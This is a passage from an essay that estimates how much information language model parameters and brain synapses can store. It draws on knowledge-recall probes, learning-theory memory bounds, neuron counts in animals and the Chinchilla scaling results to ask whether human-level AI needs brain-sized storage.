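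If a parameter holds only a few bits, a model that can recall many facts must have many parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to use this to estimate the sizes of models whose makers keep them secret. The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a particular museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Reasoning may narrow the opening year to the last 500 years, but picking the right one still takes about nine bits of information, which the model must already have stored.

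The questions fall into seven tiers, from famous facts to very obscure ones. Li set the tiers with six models of increasing size, placing each question according to the smallest model that could answer it. The seventh tier is for questions that none of them could answer. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller model got them right but a larger one missed them.

Li then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Letting a model reason at length before answering added only about two points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions. This makes sense if the test mostly measures storage, since reasoning does not supply a missing fact such as a museum's opening date.

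Scores on reasoning tests are much less closely related to size. Among the thirty models with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, size accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in those scores, compared with 90 per cent on Li's test of obscure facts. At any given size, GPQA scores rose by about two points a month as newer models came out, while scores on Li's test barely changed.

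This comparison somewhat favours Li's test, because the way he chose the questions partly guaranteed that larger models would do better. SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, is fairer evidence. Size also accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in its scores, but only ten of the models had published scores. Recall probably tracks size more closely than reasoning does, though the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

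A model's recall of a fact also depends on how often its training text states that fact. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time but the founding year only 47 per cent. People often mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. In the controlled tests with invented biographies, facts that appeared less often also took up less of the model's storage.

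Li's test has done less well at its original purpose. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of Li's analysis and found two serious problems. The code replaced negative scores on a tier with zero, although Li's paper said it didn't, which inflated small models' scores. About 9 per cent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with a plausible range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They still found a link between model size and recall.

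In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li accepted the criticisms and said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days. His revised version scores answers differently and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals are another source of error, because the test counts them as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 comes out at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at well over a trillion, but Opus 4.8 declines to answer far more often.

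### Which sizes are public

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, since its maker releases them for download. The largest in Li's set is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about one trillion. The French company Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and it also has one trillion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes the model as an open-weight mixture of experts. Its predecessor had 675 billion parameters and used 41 billion at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

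OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. The widely repeated figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is an outside estimate based on rumour. Li's figures for GPT-5.5 and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion) are inferred from test scores, so they reflect how much each model seems to know, not a count of its parameters.

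### A trillion parameters and a brain

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the one trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4 can hold 0.25 to 0.45 terabytes. The synapse-based estimate for the brain, 88 terabytes, is about 200 to 350 times as much. Landauer's estimate, 125 megabytes, is 2,000 to 3,600 times smaller than the model's capacity. If mixture-of-experts models store 1.3 times less than others, as in the biography experiment, the low end for Mistral's model falls to about 0.19 terabytes.

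These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurements. The largest model that Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens had about 20 million parameters, a fifty-thousandth of Mistral's total. They also tested the idea indirectly on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using capacity and the amount of training text to predict how reliably one could tell whether a given passage had been in that text. Four of the six predictions were within about three percentage points, and the other two missed by about four and nine. Li's results show that recall keeps improving up to 1.6 trillion parameters, but they don't show how many bits each parameter holds at that size.

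The comparison also mixes two kinds of quantity, since the 88 terabytes is a limit on what synapses could hold, while the network's figure is how much could be retrieved from a trained model. Using the same kind of quantity for both changes the result considerably.

| What the comparison counts | Brain | Network with one trillion parameters | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 150 trillion cortical synapses | 1 trillion parameters | Brain, 150 times |
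| Every possible setting | 88 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse | 2 terabytes, at 16 bits per parameter | Brain, 44 times |
| What the system could give back | 2.6 terabytes, if the cortex worked like a Hopfield network | 0.25 to 0.45 terabytes | Brain, 6 to 10 times |
| What an adult remembers, against what the network could hold | 125 megabytes | 0.25 to 0.45 terabytes | Network, 2,000 to 3,600 times |

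The last row still compares what a person has learned with the most a network could learn. A model trained on trillions of tokens is probably close to full, but some of what it stores may be useless. The network's lead in useful knowledge is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though it would have to shrink more than a thousandfold to disappear.

The brain's lead is less certain, and ranges from 6 to 150 times in the first three rows. If GPT-5.5 Pro had 17 trillion parameters, the top of Li's range for it, it could hold about 7.7 terabytes. That is less than a tenth of the 88-terabyte estimate for the brain but three times the Hopfield one. So whether any existing machine has as much storage as a brain depends on which estimate of the brain one accepts and on figures that the companies don't publish.

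### Is a parameter a synapse?

Comparisons of this kind often treat one synapse as equal to one parameter, which is convenient but hard to justify. A calculation from 2022 tried to do better and concluded that GPT-3 fell about 3,000-fold short of the cortex. It allowed 16 bits for each parameter. For each synapse it allowed 16 bits for strength and another 34 for the choice of neuron it connects to, since a network's wiring, unlike a brain's, stays fixed. The ratio is then

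(1.5 × 10^14 × 50) / (1.75 × 10^11 × 16), or about 2,700.

Measurements don't support these allowances. A synapse's strength seems to hold closer to 5 bits than 16, and a parameter holds about 2 to 3.6. The 34 bits for wiring are also far too many, because no axon can reach the whole neocortex. With the measured values and no bits for wiring, the cortex has 1,100 to 2,000 times GPT-3's storage. Counting connections alone gives a ratio of about 860. The 2022 result was therefore roughly right, partly because it overestimated the storage of both the cortex and GPT-3.

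A parameter and a synapse would not be equivalent even if we had better estimates of how many bits each stores. Fully describing a synapse may take several numbers, including its strength and how quickly it recovers after a signal. But a language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so it avoids the duplication that Byrnes suspected in the visual cortex, and one parameter might therefore replace many synapses. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

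### Hinton's inference

In an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the journalist Scott Pelley that even the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. He said a chatbot still knows far more than a person, which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

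The measurements support him on how densely networks store facts. At two bits per parameter, a full network holds about 300,000 times as much per connection as an adult does on Landauer's estimate. This comparison somewhat understates the brain's storage density, since most of the cortex is used for things other than general knowledge. But even if only a tenth of its synapses were available for what Landauer measured, the network would still hold about 30,000 times as much per connection.

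People may store little per synapse simply because they have encountered much less to store, so the difference doesn't show that the network's method of learning is better. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about 6 billion words in seventy years. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned above trained on roughly 2,000 times as much text.

Hinton also told Pelley that these systems may be better at learning than the human mind, but the biography experiment suggests otherwise. Its models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach two bits per parameter, whereas a person can learn a friend's birthday after hearing it a few times. Networks seem to store facts very compactly but, at least by this standard, learn them slowly.

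## Is brain-sized storage necessary?

People who argue that brain-sized storage is necessary usually start from the premise that human-level work takes a great deal of knowledge. Knowledge that can't be compressed any further needs as many bits of storage as it contains. The human brain is the only clear example of a system that does the full range of human intellectual work, so they conclude that measuring it reveals how many bits a machine needs.

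Few people would dispute that the work takes knowledge. A doctor who had never heard of diabetes would be little use, however quick her mind. Knowledge in turn takes storage, as a counting argument shows. A store of n bits can be in 2^n different states. If a system must be able to hold any one of 2^m different bodies of knowledge, it needs a separate state for each, because two that shared a state could not be told apart. So n must be at least m. For example, a telephone directory with a million random seven-digit numbers carries about 23 bits per number, or 2.9 megabytes in total, and no machine, however intelligent, can hold those numbers in less.

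The argument is wrong to infer from the brain that human-level intelligence needs brain-sized storage. The brain shows only that this amount is enough. Less might work, because the brain also has to handle smell, walking and balance, and it does everything with synapses that often fail to pass on a signal.

Even if a machine needs at least as much storage as the brain, the requirement depends on which figure for the brain is used. The counting step is about knowledge the brain has actually stored, so it supports a requirement of 125 megabytes on Landauer's estimate, or at most 100 gigabytes on Byrnes's corrected limit. A network with a trillion parameters can probably already hold more than that. A requirement of 88 terabytes assumes that a machine also needs the storage capacity that people never fill.

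### Trading storage for computation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test without thinking. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of a certain length in advance. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. This is an extreme case of using storage in place of computation. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and he concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is intelligent.

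With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, possible transcripts of 1,000 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but English carries about one bit per character, so roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, would read like English. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A typist who produces ten characters a second would type 1,000 in less than two minutes. People can hold such conversations with vastly less storage than a lookup table would need because they work out their replies.

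Arithmetic involves the same trade-off between storage and time on a smaller scale. A table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10^20 entries, but would give each answer in a single lookup. A schoolchild needs to remember only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying, but has to do a hundred small multiplications to get the answer. Universal search methods are at the other extreme. They try every possible program in turn, which needs very little storage but takes far too long to be practical.

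Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has claimed that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, and his hunch is that the world is too complicated for anything that stores so little knowledge to match people. A program could recompute what it had no room to store, but the chip is probably too slow for that. Sixteen megabytes is about ten times what it takes to know a language, but about an eighth of what Landauer estimated an adult remembers. Byrnes's hunch therefore seems reasonable, though unproven.

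A minimum storage requirement makes sense only if something else is also limited, such as time or the number of examples a learner sees. Mathematicians have proved that some learners need a lot of storage under such limits.

### A secret string

Suppose a learner has to discover a secret string of 1,000 bits from examples. Each example is a random 1,000-bit string with one extra bit. The extra bit gives the parity (odd or even) of the number of positions where both the random string and the secret string have a 1.

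Each example is an equation about the secret, and ordinary algebra can recover the secret from a little over 1,000 of them. Writing them down takes about a million bits, and a more careful method takes about 250,000. A learner with little more than 1,000 bits of memory could instead test every possible secret against new examples, but there are 2^1000 possible secrets.

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no method in between works with both modest memory and a modest number of examples. A learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, where n is the length of the secret, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 1,000, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, while the secret itself fits in 125 bytes. The 40,000 is an illustration and not an exact threshold, because the theorem describes what happens as secrets get longer. Raz pointed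 out that the result also gives a way to encrypt messages, because an eavesdropper with too little memory can't work out the key, even after seeing a great many encrypted messages.

The proof assumes that the learner sees each example once and can't go back to it unless it has stored it. A learner that could reread its examples might need less memory. For two readings, Garg, Raz and Tal at first proved only a weaker requirement of about n^1.5 bits. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proves the n² requirement for any fixed number of readings.

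Raz's 40,000 bits are working space. Once the learner has the answer, it can keep 1,000 bits and discard the rest. The formula n²/25 gives a brain's worth of storage, 7 × 10^14 bits, only if the secret is about 130 million bits long, and there is no reason to think that growing up resembles learning such a secret.

### Rare birds

Real data pose a different problem because much of what a learner meets is rare. In a long-tailed dataset, a few kinds of example are common and a great many appear once or not at all.

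Suppose a learner has to name the birds in photographs, and its n training pictures include thousands of robins but only one picture of some other bird, taken from an odd angle. If about one in n pictures is like that one, memorizing its label will probably help with later pictures. If such pictures are much rarer, memorizing it is a waste. One picture isn't enough to tell which is the case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a learner needs to memorize the labels of such one-off examples, including the outliers that won't help later, to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

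He gives a numerical example with 50,000 kinds of thing and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner's error rate is about 15 per cent.

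Some evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by preventing a model from memorizing any single label. In a comparison Feldman cites, a private method read 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, against 99.2 per cent for ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7 and 92.8 per cent. Private training may also lose accuracy for other reasons. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how far theorems of this kind apply to typical datasets.

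The labels take up almost no storage. One label out of ten is about 3.3 bits, so the labels for the 8,500 or so one-off examples above take up about 28,000 bits. The information needed to recognize when a label applies can take up far more.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies this requirement. A simplified version of one of its tasks uses patterns of 10,000 black or white dots. In each family of patterns, 300 dots keep the same colours and the rest are random. The learner sees one member of a family and must decide whether a new pattern belongs to that family.

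A new member will match the old one at about 5,150 dots, and an unrelated pattern will match it at about 5,000, give or take 50. Comparing them works well if the learner has kept the whole old pattern. If it has kept only 100 dots at random, it can expect 51 or 52 matches instead of 50, which is too small a difference to be useful. It also can't keep just the 300 dots that matter, because one example doesn't reveal which they are. The learner therefore has to store data that is nearly all irrelevant. Brown and colleagues proved that in tasks like this, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed share of all the data it has seen.

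A learner that sees more examples of each family can store less. Once it knows which dots are fixed, it needs to remember only about twenty of them, because an unrelated pattern matches all twenty by chance only once in a million. The positions and colours of twenty dots take fewer than 300 bits, compared with 10,000 for the whole pattern.

More examples reduce the amount of irrelevant information a learner must keep, but the rate depends on the problem, as Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu showed in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025). In the dot problem, each further example divides that amount by about four. In a similar problem, where the examples are measurements scattered around a central point, ten examples reduce it only about tenfold, and no learner can reduce it without using more examples or losing accuracy.

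More data can therefore substitute for storage. A language model trains on thousands of times as much text as anyone reads, so it may need less storage than a person does for the same idea. But a larger dataset also brings in new rare examples, which may be worth storing. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

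Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke found another reason for networks to be large in 2021. A network can often fit n examples with about n parameters, but it may fit them so jaggedly that a tiny change to an example changes its answer completely. They proved that smoothly fitting examples with noisy labels takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of measurements in each example. A standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, which gives about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the practical figure is lower. The proof also assumes that the examples are spread out somewhat like a bell curve in many dimensions and that the parameters are not enormous numbers.

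These results don't tell us the minimum storage a human brain needs. Calculating that would require knowing how many examples a person sees in a lifetime, how much information each contains and how many are one of a kind. Brown and colleagues also assume that families of examples are unrelated, which they admit greatly simplifies language and images. A child who knows cats and dogs, for example, already knows something about foxes. Most importantly, the formulas depend on the task and the data, not on the size of the brain, so a machine with different experience would have a different minimum.

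### Room to spare

People never seem to fill their brain's storage, and Raz's problem suggests one use for the spare room. The learner ends up with 1,000 bits, but while learning it needs many times more storage to hold evidence that it can't interpret yet. Perhaps much of the cortex holds evidence of this kind.

Byrnes came to a similar view in the June 2024 correction to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he admitted that he had been sloppy about the difference between storage capacity and useful stored information. He suggested that a small part of the cortex's capacity holds the picture of the world that a person believes and acts on, while the rest tracks a vast number of odd hypotheses. Almost all are false, but the brain adjusts its confidence in each as evidence arrives, and occasionally one gains enough support to join the main picture. For example, someone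 might half-notice for months that a neighbour is grumpy on certain Sundays before connecting it with the football results. A learner with no room for unlikely hypotheses would lose those early hints and need more data to reach the same conclusion.

Someone who posts as AI_WAIFU had already made a related suggestion to Byrnes, that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than large language models but have far more connections than the information requires. On this view, the surplus lets brains learn from less data and helps them run on very little power and cope with neurons that misfire and die.

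Some evidence supports the idea. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger language models reach a given level of skill after training on less text than smaller ones. Engineers also often get better results by training a large network and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes thinks his idea would explain this, since the shrinking would remove the unlikely possibilities and keep the main picture.

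But if a network can shrink after training, a machine could use a lot of storage while it learns and less afterwards. This wouldn't suit a machine that has to keep learning as it works, which Byrnes considers critical for AGI. He guesses, though, that updating unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1 per cent of the signals passing through synapses. If he's right, the machine could do most of its thinking with a compact copy of its main beliefs.

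This is a better argument for a large store than counting facts, but it doesn't establish how large the store must be. Byrnes himself had earlier found it implausible that the brain has a thousand times more connections than it needs, and nobody knows at what size extra room stops helping. A machine with more data than a person may also need less room.

### Does compact memory cost more computation?

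Jacob Cannell, who has written about the brain as a computer, raised a different objection after reading a draft of Byrnes's post. Byrnes had argued that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level machine, partly because he thought an adult's knowledge would fit in ten gigabytes. Cannell replied, in Byrnes's summary, that squeezing memory into less space increases the amount of computing needed to use it. (Byrnes warns that he may have misunderstood him.)

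In computer graphics, for example, a small neural network can store an entire three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A large indexed table takes up much more storage but finds the colour almost at once. On this view, the brain has a vast number of synapses because the extra storage reduces the computation it needs to think.

Byrnes answered with a rough comparison. GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly, so if Cannell were right, it should need much more arithmetic per thought than the brain. Byrnes estimated that the cortex performs 10^14 operations a second. He assumed that a tenth of it does work like GPT-3's and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 operations per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 operations, a tenth as many, to process one token and learn from it.

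The tenfold advantage depends on which estimates are used. GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, or 3.5 × 10^11, and learning from the token takes about twice as many again, for a total of about 10^12. Byrnes's range for the number of signals passing through the brain's synapses begins at 10^13 a second, and if the cortex does only that many operations, a thought takes 3 × 10^11, about a third of GPT-3's total. It is also debatable whether processing one token amounts to a thought. Still, the comparison gives no sign that compact memory makes thinking require thousands of times more operations, which is roughly the penalty needed to justify the gap between what the cortex could hold and what people seem to know.

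Cannell also doubted that GPT-3 could hold a hundred times as much knowledge of language and the world as a person, given how much more capable people are. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, which he attributes mostly to the way they learn. He concedes that part of this ability may be stored knowledge about how to learn. Cannell's criticism made him slightly less confident, and he hasn't ruled out that human-level intelligence needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

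### Half a brain, and a bird's

People with less brain than usual offer a more direct test. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. Many of these children grow up able to walk, talk and go to school, though disabilities are common and intelligence scores are often low. The epilepsy and its causes also do damage, so it's hard to know how much of the impairment comes from losing the hemisphere.

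Some patients do well after losing a hemisphere. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man whose left hemisphere had been surgically removed when he was five. Twenty-one years later, his language and intelligence were above normal. If his remaining hemisphere had an ordinary number of synapses, he had about half the usual storage capacity, or 44 terabytes. This refutes the claim that a mind needs a whole brain's worth of storage, but it lowers the requirement only by half, which is very little when estimates of the brain's storage differ by a factor of 700,000.

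Crows and their relatives have much smaller brains than humans. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, which performs many of the functions of the human cortex, while the human neocortex has about 20 billion. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and ravens can set aside a tool for a task they expect later. No crow does human-level work, though, so these birds show only that a small brain can do some clever things.

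Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the birds' limits may come partly from what they evolved to do. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, he called it conceivable that an intelligence no greater than a crow's, but built for science and engineering, would easily beat people at both. His analogy was chess, which people once supposed took all of a person's intelligence, until a "brain" much smaller than an insect's could play far better than any human. Byrnes roughly checked the size comparison and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network can have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses.

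Chess makes the comparison look easier than it is, because its rules fit on a page and a player can practise without learning anything else about the world. A biologist has to know about thousands of proteins, and no design can store that knowledge in fewer bits than it contains. Christiano agreed that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he thought nobody knew how much better.

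### Shrinking models

Language models provide much better evidence than crows, because people can build them at any size and give them all the same test. Researchers at Tsinghua University have measured how the size needed for a given score changes over time. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two.

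"Densing Law of LLMs" found that the highest density, or capability per parameter, among open models had been doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls more than tenfold in a year. Some of the improvement may not be real, since developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. Small models also often learn from the output of larger ones, so someone may have to build the large model first. Even so, the number of parameters needed for a given score is clearly not fixed.

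The trend probably applies much more to reasoning than to recall, given the slow progress on Li's test of obscure facts. This fits the counting argument, since better training can make reasoning more compact but can't reduce the number of bits needed to store a random fact. If human-level intelligence requires brain-sized storage, most of that storage would therefore have to be for facts, and an adult's facts don't seem to take up anywhere near 88 terabytes.

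### Knowledge kept outside the network

A model can look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model called RETRO that looked up relevant passages in a database of two trillion tokens as it generated text. RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, but it predicted text about as well on a standard collection of text.

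Looking things up in this way, called retrieval, makes the network smaller, but the knowledge still takes up room. RETRO's database contained terabytes of text, so the whole system used more storage than GPT-3. Whether retrieval counts against the storage claim depends on whether the database is considered part of the machine. People use libraries too, and these aren't counted as part of the brain's capacity, so it seems fair to count only the network for a machine.

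The Chinese company DeepSeek tried something between the two in January 2026. Its Engram design gives a language model a large table, in which it looks up entries using the last few tokens it has read. When those tokens form a familiar name or phrase, the model can fetch information about it directly instead of reconstructing it through several layers of computation. The DeepSeek team compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that needed the same amount of computing. The Engram model recalled facts better, but it gained even more on some tests of reasoning. The team argued that the table freed the other layers to do harder work. Since the model can find each entry without searching, the table can also be kept in a computer's cheap ordinary memory with little loss of speed.

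Retrieval can't replace all the knowledge stored in a network, because the network needs some of it to choose what to look up and to interpret the results. A doctor can look up the dose of a drug, but she has to suspect a disease before she can look up its treatment.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks this amount could be quite small. He believes today's models memorize far too much of the internet, and that this may even hinder their reasoning. He would like researchers to remove most of what was memorized and keep a "cognitive core" that could reason, solve problems and look up whatever it lacked. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a core with about a billion parameters might eventually be enough.

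At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can hold 250 to 450 megabytes. That is two to four times what an adult remembers by Landauer's estimate, and 200,000 to 350,000 times less than the synapses of the cortex could hold. Nobody has built such a core, and Karpathy's figure is a guess. But the measurements and theorems don't rule one out, and if one worked, it would refute the storage claim.

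## Why storage alone is not enough

Four large hard disks can hold 88 terabytes, the synapse-based estimate of the human cortex's storage capacity, but a disk only returns the data written to it. A program could search the disks and answer questions, but any intelligence involved would come from the program.

An untrained network is more like a brain than a disk is, because it has the same connections as a trained model and does the same arithmetic. Its parameters start as random numbers. A trillion of them at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, as much as after training, but the network gives every possible next token about the same probability. It also stores almost no information, because the random numbers usually come from a short program and a single starting number, called a seed, and anyone with both can regenerate all two terabytes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for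 AGI* has a similar example, in which a language model starts with 100 billion random parameters and trains on a single token.

These cases are perhaps too easy. People who think size is the main thing missing expect someone to train the machine, so an empty one isn't evidence against their view. Brains and trained networks that are less capable than smaller ones are a harder test of it.

### An elephant's neurons

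An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's and has about three times as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion, compared with an average of 86 billion in people. They cut the right half of one elephant's brain into 381 pieces, ground them into a liquid with freely floating cell nuclei, and counted the nuclei in small samples, using a stain to show which ones came from neurons. They doubled the result to cover the other half.

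The elephant's cerebellum, which helps control movement, contained 97.5 per cent of the brain's neurons. Its cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the 16.3 billion that the same method finds in the human cortex. (The AI Impacts figure of 20 billion is somewhat higher.) The researchers speculate that the elephant needs such a large cerebellum to control its trunk, which has no bones and can bend anywhere.

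People usually conclude from the elephant brain that neurons in the cortex matter more for intelligence than neurons elsewhere, but counting neurons doesn't measure storage. Most neurons in the cerebellum have few synapses, so the elephant's 250 billion may add less storage than their number suggests. The elephant's cortical neurons are 10 to 40 times larger on average than those of other mammals, and may have more synapses each. They would need about 27,000 each to match the 150 trillion in the human cortex, roughly three times as many as a human cortical neuron has. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues did not compare synapses. If elephants do have that many, their cortex has as much storage as ours without human-level intelligence. If they have fewer, their brain is bigger than ours but has less storage in the cortex, where most of the thinking happens.

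Neuron counts for whales are more disputed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. They used stereology, which means counting cells in tissue samples and scaling up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the grinding method instead and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale. Researchers had earlier used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that they sampled too little tissue.

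Their count covers half the brain of one minke whale, and their figure for the pilot whale, around 3 billion cortical neurons, is only a prediction. Herculano-Houzel, who also worked on this study, has a theory that the number of cortical neurons predicts intelligence. If the pilot whale really had 37 billion, it would have more than twice as many as a person. That would be evidence against her theory, and the number of cortical neurons would be a poor guide to intelligence too.

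### Chinchilla and Gopher

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that a language model could beat one four times its size without more computation in training. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla had 70 billion. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Gopher could store 70 to 126 gigabytes and Chinchilla only 18 to 32. Yet Chinchilla did better on nearly every task DeepMind measured. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, which was over seven points more than Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters.

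Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computation, developers can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter, and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, or 20 per parameter. Developers had been making their models larger while leaving the amount of text about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that doubling one means doubling the other.

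The DeepMind team also fitted a formula to their results, which helps explain why Chinchilla won. It adds two penalties to the smallest number of bits that any model would need to record a token of text. One penalty is for having too few parameters and the other is for having read too little. Gopher's penalties come to about 0.08 bits a token for size and 0.36 for text, a total of 0.44. Chinchilla's are 0.12 and 0.24, a total of 0.36. Gopher was already so large that extra parameters helped it very little, while more text would have helped a lot. (Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in this formula in 2024. Its corrected version puts a lower price on the shortage of text, but Chinchilla still comes out ahead.)

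The original formula also predicts that a model as large as Gopher, trained on as much text as Chinchilla, would beat both, with a total penalty of 0.32 bits. Training it would take four times as much compute. So Gopher's extra storage could have been useful if its developers had trained it on more text. Since the two models learned in essentially the same way, the result is evidence against judging progress by size alone, but not against the claim that the right algorithms are known.

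Not every model needs exactly 20 tokens per parameter, either. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

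### Training the same network differently

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in both size and training data. More recent experiments start from a single model and change only its training, so any difference in skill comes from the training, not the number of parameters.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained copies of one model, the student, with different teachers. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher, a more capable model, gives feedback on each token. The student was tested on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It scored 29.3 per cent before training and 46.9, 39.1 or 31.5 per cent afterwards, depending on the teacher. Each score is an average over 256 attempts at every problem, so lucky guesses explain little of the difference, though 30 problems is a small set.

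A better teacher did not necessarily produce a better student. Across three sets of competition problems, the teacher that produced the best student averaged 60.5 per cent, and its student reached 56.6 per cent. The most capable teacher averaged 71.1 per cent, but its student reached only 49.4 per cent.

In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters initially solved 4.17 per cent of AIME competition problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers, raised this to 10.83 per cent. A second method reached the same score without using any correct answers, by training the model to concentrate on solutions it already gave a high probability. Using the second method after the first raised the score to 12.92 per cent. The training questions were word problems for schoolchildren, much easier than the AIME problems.

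With the second method, the model had only questions to practise on, so it probably learned very little new mathematics. Its score still more than doubled, and most of that improvement must have come from using what it already knew. But it failed nearly nine problems in ten, so better use of stored knowledge can't make up for everything missing from the store.

Training can also make a model worse. In *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning on its own shortened the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model but lowered its accuracy on AIME problems. When the same model started with ten rounds of supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions, its accuracy rose, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. The two stages together tended to help larger models more, and the supervised stage did little for a model with 1.5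 billion parameters.

Better methods can have a much larger effect over several years. For example, Li cites a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU.

### Reaching the store in time

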